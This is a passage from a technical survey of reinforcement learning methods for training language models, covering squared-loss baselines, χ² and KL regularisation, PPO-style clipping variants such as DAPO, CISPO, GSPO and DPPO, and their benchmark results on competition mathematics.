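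The minimiser is therefore a compromise. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier and setting the derivative to zero gives

log ρ(y) = ηA(y) − cρ(y)

where c is the one number that brings the total probability to one. The exact KL step also subtracts something from every answer, but it subtracts the same amount, log Z_t(x), from each. Here the subtraction is proportional to ρ(y), so it falls mostly on the answers that are becoming more probable. In the example c is 0.94. A correct answer's target of 9 loses 7.0 and ends at 2.0, which makes the answer 7.5 times as probable. A wrong answer's target of −1 loses only 0.26, and its probability falls to 0.28 of what it was.

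Because ρ(y) appears on both sides, solving the equation takes the Lambert W function. W(z) is the number w for which we^w = z, so W(0) = 0 and W(e) = 1, and for large z it grows a little more slowly than log z. The solution is

ρ(y) = W(c exp(ηA(y)))/c

The table compares one step of this kind with the exact KL step, for the prompt with a 10% success rate.

| η | Success, exact KL step | Success, mean-reward loss | Wrong answers multiplied by, exact | Wrong answers multiplied by, mean-reward |
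|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 22% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 75% | 0.00045 | 0.28 |
| 50 | practically 100% | 99.4% | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.007 |

At η = 50, both steps almost solve the problem, but the exact step reduces the probability of the wrong answers to nearly zero, while the mean-reward step leaves 0.7% of that probability.

### The χ² penalty

The χ² divergence (pronounced "chi-squared") measures how far the ratios are from 1:

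χ²(π‖π_t) = average of (ρ(y) − 1)² over answers from π_t

The χ² divergence is never smaller than KL(π‖π_t), and it increases much more when ratios are large. The KL divergence is the mean of log ρ over answers from the new policy, while χ² is the mean of ρ over the same answers, minus 1. An answer that has become 100 times as probable therefore counts as 4.6 in the first mean and 100 in the second.

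Xu and colleagues prove that the minimiser of the Kimi loss is also the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t) − (c/2η) χ²(π‖π_t)

with the same c as before. The proof consists of setting the derivative of this objective to zero, which leads back to the equation for log ρ(y).

The weight of the χ² penalty depends on the prompt. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate p, it is about ηp(1 − p)/4 when η is small, which is negligible next to the KL weight of 1/η. As η grows, the KL weight goes to zero but the χ² weight tends to p(1 − p)/2, so setting η to 200 almost removes the KL penalty and leaves the χ² penalty in place.

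This limit looks wrong at first. The weight p(1 − p)/2 is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero on hard prompts, yet the penalty is supposed to restrain the policy most on exactly those prompts. The explanation is that the divergence itself is larger there. If the success rate moves from p to q, and all correct answers rise by the same factor, then

χ² = (q − p)²/(p(1 − p))

Going from p = 50% to q = 100% gives a χ² of 1, and going from 10% to 100% gives 9. Multiplying χ² by the weight cancels its denominator and leaves a penalty of (q − p)²/2.

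The slope of that penalty is q − p. Each unit of success adds 1 to the expected reward, so near full success the penalty cancels 1 − p of this gain and leaves p. At p = 0.9, nine tenths of the gain from removing the last wrong answers remains, and at p = 0.1, one tenth remains. Only this remainder opposes the KL penalty, so for large η the mean-reward step multiplies the probability of wrong answers by about e^(−ηp). The exact step multiplies it by about e^(−η)/p. At p = 0.1 and η = 50, these factors are the 0.007 and 2 × 10⁻²¹ in the table.

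The added regularisation weakens as the policy improves. With η = 10, if the success rate on a prompt starts at 1%, it rises to 26% after one mean-reward step and to 95% after two. The exact update raises it to 99.6% in one step.

### The same loss as a fitting error plus a squared KL divergence

Huang and colleagues split the loss in a different way. Let u(y) be (1/η) log ρ(y), as in the previous section, so that the loss is the average of (u − A)² over answers from π_t. An average square is a variance plus a squared mean. The advantages A average zero, and u averages −(1/η) KL(π_t‖π), so

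L(π) = fitting error + (1/η²) KL(π_t‖π)²

The fitting error is the variance of u − A. It is zero for the exact mirror descent step, where u and the reward differ only by a constant. The second term is zero only if the policy doesn't change. For the 10% prompt with η = 10, the two terms are as follows:

| Policy | Success rate | Fitting error | Squared KL term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_t, unchanged | 10% | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 |
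| Minimiser of the loss | 75% | 0.0407 | 0.0088 | 0.0495 |
| Exact KL step | 99.96% | 0 | 0.4486 | 0.4486 |

By this measure, the exact step is five times worse than leaving the policy alone.

This KL divergence takes the two policies in the opposite order from the one in the mirror descent penalty. It averages over the old policy's answers, so it is large when the new policy gives much lower probability to answers that the old one often gave. On a hard prompt, most of those answers are wrong, and the update is meant to make them less likely.

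On the face of it the two accounts disagree, since one has a χ² penalty and the other a squared KL divergence in reverse. The number c connects them. If one averages the equation log ρ = ηA − cρ over answers from π_t, the advantages drop out and ρ averages 1, which leaves

c = KL(π_t‖π_{t+1})

The χ² weight in the first account, c/2η, is therefore the divergence from the second account, evaluated at the solution and divided by 2η. The further the solution is from the old policy, the heavier the χ² penalty. Nobody could write down the χ² objective before solving the problem, because its weight depends on the solution. Huang and colleagues' split holds for every policy, including a partly trained one.

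Huang and colleagues treat the extra term as a bias, because it pulls the policy away from the mirror descent target that their convergence proof relies on. Xu and colleagues, who train with η between 10 and 200, regard the same deviation as a source of stability. A smaller η reduces the bias, but sampling more answers doesn't remove it, since even the exact mean reward differs from b*. Huang and colleagues bound the resulting fitting error by a term of order η⁴, so halving η cuts the bound by a factor of 16. In the example, the fitting error of the minimiser falls from 0.0407 at η = 10 to 0.0004 at η = 1.

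Huang and colleagues do credit the mean baseline with one advantage. If the policy is log-linear, the Kimi loss is convex in the weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The fitting error is quadratic in the weights, and KL(π_t‖π) is convex and never negative, so its square is also convex. With b* as the baseline, the second term becomes the square of KL(π_t‖π)/η − (b* − mean reward). That expression is negative near π_t, so squaring it no longer preserves convexity. Huang and colleagues prove convexity only in a region around π_t.

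### Slower progress against smaller errors

The exact KL step is faster with unlimited data, but trainers have to estimate the baseline from a few answers per prompt, which is the argument for the mean-reward step.

The table gives the resulting root-mean-square error in the target log probability for the 10% prompt with η = 50, when each answer's baseline comes from the other answers in its group.

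| Answers per prompt | Mean reward | Exponential estimate of b* |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.9 | 21.6 |
| 64 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

With 16 answers, nearly all the error of the exponential estimate comes from the 21% of cases in which the other 15 answers are all wrong. In those cases its target is too high by 48, compared with 5 for the mean-reward target. When groups are large enough that such cases are rare, the exponential estimate is better, because its error depends on the relative error in p, while the error of the mean-reward target depends on the absolute error times η.

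Xu and colleagues derive the same pattern in general. The exponential estimate is unreliable until the number of answers is well above 1/p, and simulations with η = 20 and success rates from 1% to 20% show the same. The mean baseline therefore helps most early in training and on hard prompts. On easier prompts, or with large groups, its error can exceed that of the exponential estimate, so they suggest adjusting the KL weight to each prompt's success rate but leave that for later work.

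They then use the comparison to bound the failure rate after one step. With high probability, it is at most the old failure rate times the ideal factor, which is about e^(−ηp) for the mean-reward step, plus an error term. The error term depends on the number of answers n, incomplete optimisation, and the error in the targets.

The bound rests on four assumptions:

- The policy class is finite, and the logarithm of its size enters the bound.
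- The class contains the ideal solution exactly (realisability).
- No policy in the class changes any answer's log probability by more than some constant B.
- The optimiser comes within a fixed distance of the lowest possible loss on the sampled answers.

The third assumption seems to favour the mean baseline. For the class to contain the ideal solution, B has to be at least about ηp for the mean-reward step and about η − log(1/p) for the exact one. At p = 0.1 and η = 50, these minimums are about 5 and 48. But the bound in this first version of the analysis contains an error that more data can't reduce, because the mean-reward targets for correct answers are far above the values that the ideal solution gives them (45 against 2.3 in the example).

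A second analysis removes this error. Its key step is an identity. Let s(y) be the change in log probability under a policy π, and s*(y) the change under the ideal solution π_{t+1}. If one measures the loss as half the average of (s − ηA)², then

loss(π) − loss(π_{t+1}) = ½ × average of (s − s*)² + c KL(π_{t+1}‖π)

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so any policy whose loss is close to the minimum is also close to the ideal solution, even though neither meets the targets. However, η replaces B in the leading error term, which makes that term the same order for both baselines. The mean baseline's remaining advantage is its smaller target error when n and p are small.

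The bound is too loose to be useful at realistic settings. With a class of only a million policies and 8,192 answers per training step, the number used in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the leading error term alone adds about 7 to the bound at η = 50, p = 0.1 and 90% confidence, ignoring constants, while the failure rate it bounds can't exceed 1.

The assumption of a finite policy class also matters for the regularisation. Sixteen sampled answers are a vanishing share of all possible answers. A policy that could set every probability separately would meet all 16 targets exactly and keep the total at one with a tiny reduction elsewhere, so the constraint that produces the χ² penalty would have practically no effect. The penalty appears only if making one correct answer more probable does the same for the many correct answers that nobody sampled. A small policy class forces this to happen.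 A large neural network generalises this way to some extent, but the theory doesn't establish how far.

### Experiments on competition mathematics

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The second model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its 30 billion parameters for each token. At each step the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, and the trainer then made 16 updates with 32 problems each. By the last update, the answers came from a policy that was 15 updates old.

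The first baseline, GRPO, ran on the same schedule without a KL penalty. The second, for the smaller model, was an on-policy policy gradient with new answers sampled for every update. The third was GSPO, a GRPO variant designed to stay stable on mixture-of-experts models. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, and each score is the average over 32 attempts per problem.

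| Model | Method | η | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GRPO | – | 17.1% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| 7B | GSPO | – | 15.5% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| 7B | On-policy gradient | – | 18.7% | 18.3% | 18.5% |
| 7B | Mean-reward loss | 200 | 19.7% | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| 7B | Mean-reward loss | 100 | 17.6% | 17.5% | 17.6% |
| 7B | Mean-reward loss | 50 | 22.5% | 16.7% | 19.6% |
| 30B | GRPO | – | 36.6% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
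| 30B | GSPO | – | 53.3% | 34.6% | 44.0% |
| 30B | Mean-reward loss | 100 | 50.0% | 35.1% | 42.6% |
| 30B | Mean-reward loss | 10 | 50.8% | 37.2% | 44.0% |

With its best settings, the mean-reward loss beats GRPO by about 6 and 12 points on the two models. On the larger model, though, GSPO does just as well (43.96% against 44.01%), so the gap with GRPO there may reflect GRPO's known trouble with mixture-of-experts models more than any strength of the squared loss. On the smaller model, GSPO is no better than GRPO, and the mean-reward loss beats both. It also does better there on the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts and on the accuracy of the majority answer.

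Training with the mean-reward loss took 0.0126 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.0569 for the on-policy gradient, which Xu and colleagues report as a 4.6-fold saving. All of the saving came from generation, which is more efficient in large batches; the updates took slightly longer. GRPO with the same large batches would presumably save about as much time, but its accuracy on the 7B model was nearly 5 points below that of the on-policy run. The mean-reward loss kept the accuracy of on-policy training while using older answers.

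Smaller differences in the table are hard to trust. The two editions of AIME together have only 60 problems, all of one kind. On the 7B model, the middle value of η scored 2 points lower than the values on either side, which is more likely noise than a real effect. The researchers tried three values of η on the smaller model and two on the larger one, and their headline comparisons use a value with the highest average on the test problems. They report only one configuration each for GRPO and GSPO. The paper states that the method "significantly outperforms" GRPO, while in a summary for general readers Xu and colleagues call it "stable and competitive", a description that also fits its result against GSPO.

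They also compared the mean reward directly with the exponential estimate of b*, which the work on OAPL had not done. On the 7B model, training with the exponential estimate was highly unstable and could collapse, even with a much smaller η. This is evidence against estimating b* at large η from the 15 other answers in a group, where the sampling error is largest. It is weaker evidence about OAPL, which computes its baseline with η = 1 and includes each answer's own reward.

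It is less certain how much of the stability comes from the χ² penalty, but one observation supports the theory. For the last batch of each step, the researchers recorded the largest drop in log probability. These drops were smaller with the mean baseline than with the exponential estimate, and they grew with accuracy, as the factor e^(−ηp) predicts.

The training runs also differed from the setting of the theorem. Each answer contributed to only one update, so the optimiser was unlikely to get near the minimum that the theorem describes. Rewards were +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which doubles the effective η. The implementation divided each answer's loss by its length. When the derivation includes this division, the subtracted term cρ(y) is multiplied by the answer's length, so the longer of two correct answers gains less. The loss in these experiments therefore favours short answers, an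 effect that the χ² account leaves out.

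## Clipping and alternative measures of policy change

The squared losses in the last two sections include a term that limits each update. GRPO and most of its variants instead use PPO's clipping, which ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update.

### Why an update needs a limit

When a trainer takes several gradient steps on one batch, each token's importance ratio corrects for the change in that token's own probability. It doesn't correct for the change in how likely the policy is to write the text before it. The objective is therefore accurate only near the policy that wrote the answers. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error for an answer of T tokens, with rewards between −1 and 1, by

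2T(T − 1)D²

Here D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions, where total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For 1,000 tokens, an error below 0.1 requires D below about 0.0002. This limit is too strict to use in training, but the formula shows why long answers need small policy changes.

The two policies can differ even before the first gradient step because of the mismatch between generating and training programs that OAPL allows for. One cause is rounding. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a run in which the two programs' token probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.9, and the reward didn't grow. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation to about 0.99 and fixed the problem. In mixture-of-experts models,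 the two programs may also send the same token to different experts, which amplifies the discrepancy (*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, 2025).

Updates need a limit even when the learning rate is tiny. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 MATH problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. When they used importance ratios without a limit, the gap between the two programs' probabilities kept growing until performance collapsed.

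### The clipped objective case by case

For a token with importance ratio ρ and advantage A, PPO and GRPO maximise the smaller of two numbers:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With the usual ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Inside them the two numbers are equal. Outside them there are four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | ρA | Clipped ratio × A | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
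|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.75 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.2 | −1.25 | Lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first row, a token from a good answer has become 25% more probable. The objective is constant at 1.2 for any ratio above 1.2, so the gradient is zero. In the second row, a token from a good answer has become less probable, perhaps as a side effect of other updates, and the gradient still pushes its probability back up. The last two rows show the same cases for bad answers, with the directions reversed.

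Where the gradient isn't zero, it equals ρA ∇log π, so the ratio ρ also acts as a weight. For a bad answer, this weight has no upper limit, so a token that has become ten times as probable gets ten times the weight. For a good answer, a token whose ratio has risen to 1.19 gets more than twice the weight of one whose ratio has fallen to 0.5. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) calls this a self-reinforcing loop, since the tokens that have already become more probable gain the most.

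### Why clipping doesn't bound the policy

The toy policy with one weight illustrates Ritter and colleagues' objection that clipping can't undo a first step that is too large. With a learning rate of 10, the first step raises the weight from 0 to 2.5 and the success rate from 50% to 92%. The ratio is now 1.85 for the right answer and 0.15 for the wrong one. Both ratios are outside the clipping limits, so both gradients are zero and the policy stays at 92%, whereas a ratio of 1.2 for the right answer would have meant a success rate of 60%.

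In a language model, a clipped token's probability can also keep changing because it depends on the same weights as tokens that are still inside the limits. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 result by Wang and colleagues that clipping does not bound the KL divergence.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Qi and colleagues compare a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 with one whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The common token has a ratio of 0.81, which is within the clipping limits, though 19% of the probability at that position has moved to other tokens. The rare token has a ratio of 100 but has gained only 1% of the probability. Half of |ρ − 1| equals the total variation distance when averaged over many sampled tokens, but clipping uses only the one token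 sampled at each position.

### More room for rare tokens

With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so it has no effect. *DAPO* (2025) attributes a failure in ByteDance's GRPO runs to this asymmetry. The policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, fell quickly, and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

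DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The effect compounds over successive batches. If a token reaches the upper limit in ten batches in a row, its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.062 under the old limit and to 0.118 under the new one.

The team added DAPO's changes one at a time to a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B that scored 30% on AIME 2024. Ignoring answers cut off for length raised the score to 36%, and raising the upper clipping limit then brought it to 38%. The last change, replacing groups in which every answer received the same reward, gave the largest gain, from 42% to 50%. On its own, a two-point gain on 30 problems is weak evidence for the higher limit, but entropy also stayed clearly higher. *Part I* (2025), a study of common reinforcement learning tricks, likewise found that a higher upper limit slowed the loss of entropy in aligned models.

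*DCPO* (2025) makes the clipping limits depend on each token's probability under the old policy. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8% on AIME 2024, against 32.1% for GRPO and 31.6% for DAPO. DCPO also changed how advantages are normalised, so the new limits may account for only part of the improvement.

ByteDance's team kept the lower limit because it expected that loosening it would push tokens' probabilities to zero. The title of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits that expectation. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with limits removed only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. The model learned much faster at first when they removed only the lower limit, but its entropy then collapsed. They got the best results by removing both.

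### Keeping the gradient of every token

MiniMax found that clipping limited training on words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a turn in a chain of reasoning. These words were rare in its base model's answers. Their probability ratios rose sharply after the first update on a batch, and clipping then excluded them from the remaining updates. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, and DAPO's higher clipping limit helped less than the company had hoped.

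Its remedy, Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), caps the weight instead of the objective. Each token contributes

min(ρ, 1 + ε) A ∇log π

and the optimiser treats the capped ratio as a constant. Suppose a token in a correct answer has risen from 0.001 to 0.003. Its ratio is 3, so GRPO ignores it. With a cap of 2, CISPO gives it a weight of 2 and keeps raising it. The cap also applies to bad answers, where PPO's weight has no upper limit. The price, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, is some bias in exchange for lower variance.

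CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps, with Qwen2.5-32B as the base model. MiniMax still used CISPO in 2026, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO had the best final performance among recent algorithms.

But CISPO caps only the weight, so a token's probability can keep moving in the same direction as long as the trainer reuses the batch. In the test on 1,460 solvable problems, CISPO collapsed earlier than the same method without the cap. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap mostly affects rare tokens and so biases the update against them. MiniMax had already repaired most of the mismatch between its two programs, which may be why it didn't run into this problem.

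### Exploration and the sum of the advantages

Looser clipping may not be enough to make a policy explore. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), a University of Hong Kong paper accepted at NeurIPS 2026, traces GRPO's weak exploration to the advantages themselves. Imagine a policy with a separate score for every possible answer, and let S be the sum of the advantages in a group. A gradient step with learning rate λ changes the score of an answer that is not in the group by

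−λSπ(y|x)

Subtracting the group mean makes S zero, so a correct answer that nobody sampled gets no direct push. If the trainer shrinks the advantages of correct answers, S becomes negative and the scores of all unsampled answers rise. That includes the wrong ones, and the most probable rise the most. (In a real language model, unsampled answers also move because they share weights with sampled ones.)

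*你的模型越训越「不敢想」* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the experiments, which used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Enlarging the advantages of correct answers made the entropy collapse. Shrinking them made the model explore more, but training tended to break down later. The proposed method therefore shrinks them early in training and shrinks them less as the average reward rises, while shifting weight from easy problems to hard ones. Added to DAPO, it raised the average score on AIME 2025, over budgets of 1 to 256 attempts, from 52.2% to 53.3%. This gain is about a third of a problem on a 30-problem test, so the finding about how advantages affect exploration is more interesting than the improvement in score.

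### One ratio for the whole answer

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, reports a different failure, mainly in mixture-of-experts models. After one gradient step on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts used for the same answer had changed. The token ratios fluctuated so much that GRPO failed to converge unless the trainer recorded which experts the old policy had used and forced the new policy to reuse them.

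Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the answer:

s = [π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)]^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so swings in opposite directions largely cancel. GSPO applies the clipped objective to s and either keeps or drops the entire answer. Zheng and colleagues argue that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward, which is the whole answer.

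Because s is an average, its limits have to be much tighter. The GSPO paper used 0.9997 and 1.0004. The upper limit lets the probability of a whole answer grow far more when the answer is long, by a factor of 1.49 for 1,000 tokens and about 55 for 10,000.

Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO, using four updates per batch and tuned clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. With the same computation, GSPO did better on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. It also didn't need to replay expert routing. The researchers concluded that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

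The weight itself probably contributes little, because inside the limits s is so close to 1 that multiplying by it changes almost nothing. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B by removing the weight from the gradient and keeping the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. So in practice GSPO is close to a plain policy gradient that skips answers whose probability has already moved.

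GSPO is still used, for example as the basis for training search agents in *Glasseek* (2026). However, *HISPO* (2026) points out that GSPO can't distinguish between parts of a long chain of reasoning.

### Masks that measure probability

Clipping is equivalent to multiplying each token's gradient by a mask, which is 0 in the two cases where the objective is flat and 1 otherwise. The MiniMax team wrote CISPO in this more general form, so that a trainer can choose which tokens to drop separately from how to weight them. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes a method that masks whole answers instead, accepting or rejecting each one and keeping the full, uncapped ratio for those it accepts.

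Qi and colleagues looked for the smallest mask that prevents collapse. They started with the unlimited method that had failed on the 1,460 problems and blocked updates only on tokens from bad answers, and only once the token's probability had fallen by 0.5 or more. These updates never exceeded about 0.5% of the total, but blocking them kept training stable. Training still collapsed when the threshold was 0.8. They think one likely reason is that heavily penalising a token to which the model assigns high probability damages what it learned in pretraining.

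Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) drops a token if the update would push it further from the sampling policy and the next-token distribution has already changed too much. Clipping applies the same direction rule but measures change by the token's probability ratio. Computing the change in distribution over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, |π − π_old|. With a threshold of 0.1, a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 would be large enough to drop the token, but a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 would not. A version that tracks the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

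The choice of old probabilities also matters. Many open-source programs recompute them with the training software and clip relative to the recomputed values. When Qi and colleagues did this with DPPO, a previously stable run collapsed. Using the probabilities from the sampling software, as OAPL does, avoids this problem and saves about 25% of the training compute.

In five larger experiments on mathematics, four of them with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO learned faster and reached higher AIME scores than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. DPPO also stayed stable, while GRPO and CISPO each collapsed in at least one setting. DPPO without expert replay outperformed GRPO and CISPO with it, so methods other than GSPO's whole-answer ratio can also train mixture-of-experts models without replay.

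### A penalty in place of clipping

Çağatan and colleagues drop the flat region altogether. Their Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO) adapts an earlier method for simulated control tasks and maximises

ρA − (|A|/2ε)(ρ − 1)²

For A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the slope of this objective is 1 at a ratio of 1, zero at 1.2 and −1 at 1.4. If a token's ratio rises above 1.2, gradient ascent therefore lowers it back towards 1.2. In the toy example, the policy that jumped to 92% would return to 60%.

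A comparison of GRPO and CFPO used 80 Qwen2.5 models trained with different amounts of data reuse. GRPO became unstable at about eight passes over each batch, and most of its runs collapsed by 16. CFPO stayed stable longer, although its 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models also broke down at 16. The two methods had about the same accuracy on MATH500, but CFPO did worse on GSM8K at those two sizes, apparently because its models followed instructions less well.

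The differences were larger with a learned reward. Çağatan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for chat with leave-one-out advantages, using either clipping or the quadratic penalty:

| Test | Before training | Clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 59.6% | 47.0% | 55.6% |
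| Average of six general tests | 60.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |

With clipping, the model raised its reward partly by writing longer answers. CFPO kept answer length stable and preserved more of the model's original abilities. However, both runs used default settings chosen for clipping, and CFPO changes the model more slowly, so a clipped run with a lower learning rate might also have preserved more of those abilities.

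CFPO's penalty depends on the ratio, so it restricts rare tokens just as clipping does. Other methods limit the change in a whole distribution. *TROLL* (2025) projects each next-token distribution to the closest one within a fixed KL divergence of the old policy, so the new policy stays within that limit. *QUATRO* (2026) controls the size of the policy change separately for each prompt.

### When the learned reward is wrong

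The average of (ρ − 1)² over the old policy's tokens is the χ² divergence from the previous section, where the mean-reward baseline produced a χ² penalty towards the latest policy as an unintended side effect. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) deliberately add a χ² penalty towards a fixed reference policy to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward.

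A reward model learns from answers that the reference policy wrote, so it can be badly wrong about answers that this policy almost never writes. The KL penalty gives only weak protection against these errors because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose there are three kinds of answer, and the reward model greatly overrates the rarest. The last two columns show the policies that maximise the learned reward minus each of two penalties, with each penalty's weight set close to its best value.

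| Kind of answer | Learned reward | True reward | Reference policy | KL penalty | KL and χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 89.9% | 18.7% | 0.03% |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 62.5% | 97.1% |
| Overrated | 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 18.7% | 2.9% |

No KL weight can raise the share of good answers above 62.5%. A weaker penalty shifts the policy towards overrated answers, and a stronger one keeps it on ordinary answers. In the KL column, overrated answers are 187 times as probable as under the reference policy. They add about 1 to the KL divergence but 35 to the χ² divergence, so the combined penalty can allow good answers to become much more probable while still limiting the probability of overrated ones.

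The χ² divergence also has a direct link to reward errors. Suppose the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of e on the reference policy's answers. Its average error on another policy's answers weights each of them by ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most

e √(1 + χ²)

A penalty on χ² therefore limits how far the learned reward can mislead the policy. The KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee.

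Huang, Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, χ² preference optimisation, doesn't train a separate reward model. It is DPO with log ρ replaced by ρ + log ρ, where ρ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability before training. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has weight β, the best policy makes no answer more than 1 + R/β times as probable as it was before training, up to a constant. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

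They prove that, after training on n comparisons, the policy falls short of any policy π* by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the χ² divergence of π* from the reference policy. If π* writes only correct answers and the reference policy is right 10% of the time, C can be as low as 10. For DPO, the corresponding number depends on the worst policy that the network could represent, even if π* stays close to the reference.

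The guarantee covers training on a fixed set of comparisons. It assumes that the network can represent the ideal solution, that the log ratios stay within a known range, and that people's choices follow a standard statistical model of preferences. Its constant grows as e^(2R), and reaching the √C rate also requires choosing β using C, which nobody knows in advance. If a program checks every answer correctly, the policy has no reward errors to exploit.

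### Squared distance and learned mirror maps

Any mirror map generates a divergence that could replace KL. In the Oxford thesis *Optimization Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Alfano (2025) searched for better maps with evolution strategies. These perturb the map at random, train a policy with each version and move towards the versions that did well. Negative entropy, the map that generates KL, was rarely the best choice on the thesis's benchmarks.

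Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond KL Divergence*, apply this idea to language models in Group-Based Mirror Policy Optimization. They keep Dr. GRPO's advantage estimates and replace the KL penalty towards the reference policy with another Bregman divergence, summed over the tokens. One version uses half the squared distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities. The others use a neural network with 380 parameters as the mirror map, with the parameters either left at random values or improved by evolution.

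They trained Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, and averaged the results over three seeds. MBPP is a set of short Python problems. The HumanEval column shows how well the models trained on MBPP did on another set of programming problems.

| Penalty | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 77.7% | 58.3% | 53.5% |
| KL (Dr. GRPO) | 81.2% | 59.8% | 62.1% |
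| Squared distance | 86.7% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Random mirror map | 85.1% | 60.1% | 59.5% |
| Evolved mirror map | 85.5% | 60.8% | 60.7% |

The gain of 5.5 points on GSM8K is too large to be noise, since the three seeds varied by less than a point. The gains on MBPP are at most 1 point on 500 test problems, and no new penalty beats KL on HumanEval. The evolved map required 180 training runs and scored 0.4 points higher than the random one on GSM8K and 0.7 points higher on MBPP.

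Yuan and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence matters and that random maps are good enough for most purposes. But their comparison changed the strength of the penalty as well as the type of divergence. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.01, while the listed weight for the other divergences is 0.0001. For a token with two options whose probabilities move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), the KL penalty is 0.0019 and the squared-distance penalty is 0.000009, about 200 times smaller.

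The random maps are probably weaker still. If they started from the same random values as the evolutionary search, their parameters were typically about 0.01 in size. The part of the map that reproduces the KL divergence would then act as a KL penalty with a weight of about 0.000001, and it could have the wrong sign. A penalty this small is unlikely to help because of its random shape. A simpler explanation is that the KL penalty was hurting Dr. GRPO's performance on GSM8K. DAPO and CISPO both omit that penalty. Yuan and colleagues don't report a run with no penalty or one with a smaller KL weight, either of which could show whether the new divergences add anything.

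## How fast the methods converge

Convergence speed can be measured in outer iterations, gradient steps, samples or clock time, and a method can be fast by one measure and slow by another. An outer iteration is one round of collecting answers and improving the policy. In mirror descent, it ends by resetting the reference policy. Each outer iteration contains one or more gradient steps, which change the weights. The number of samples is the number of answers the policy generates. Clock time depends on all three counts and on the hardware. The 4.6-fold saving of Xu and colleagues, for example, was in clock time per token.

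The step sizes in exact mirror descent add up, so a trainer can always reduce the number of outer iterations by raising the step size η. But the policy then has to move further in each iteration, which takes more gradient steps and more samples.

### Rates for exact mirror descent

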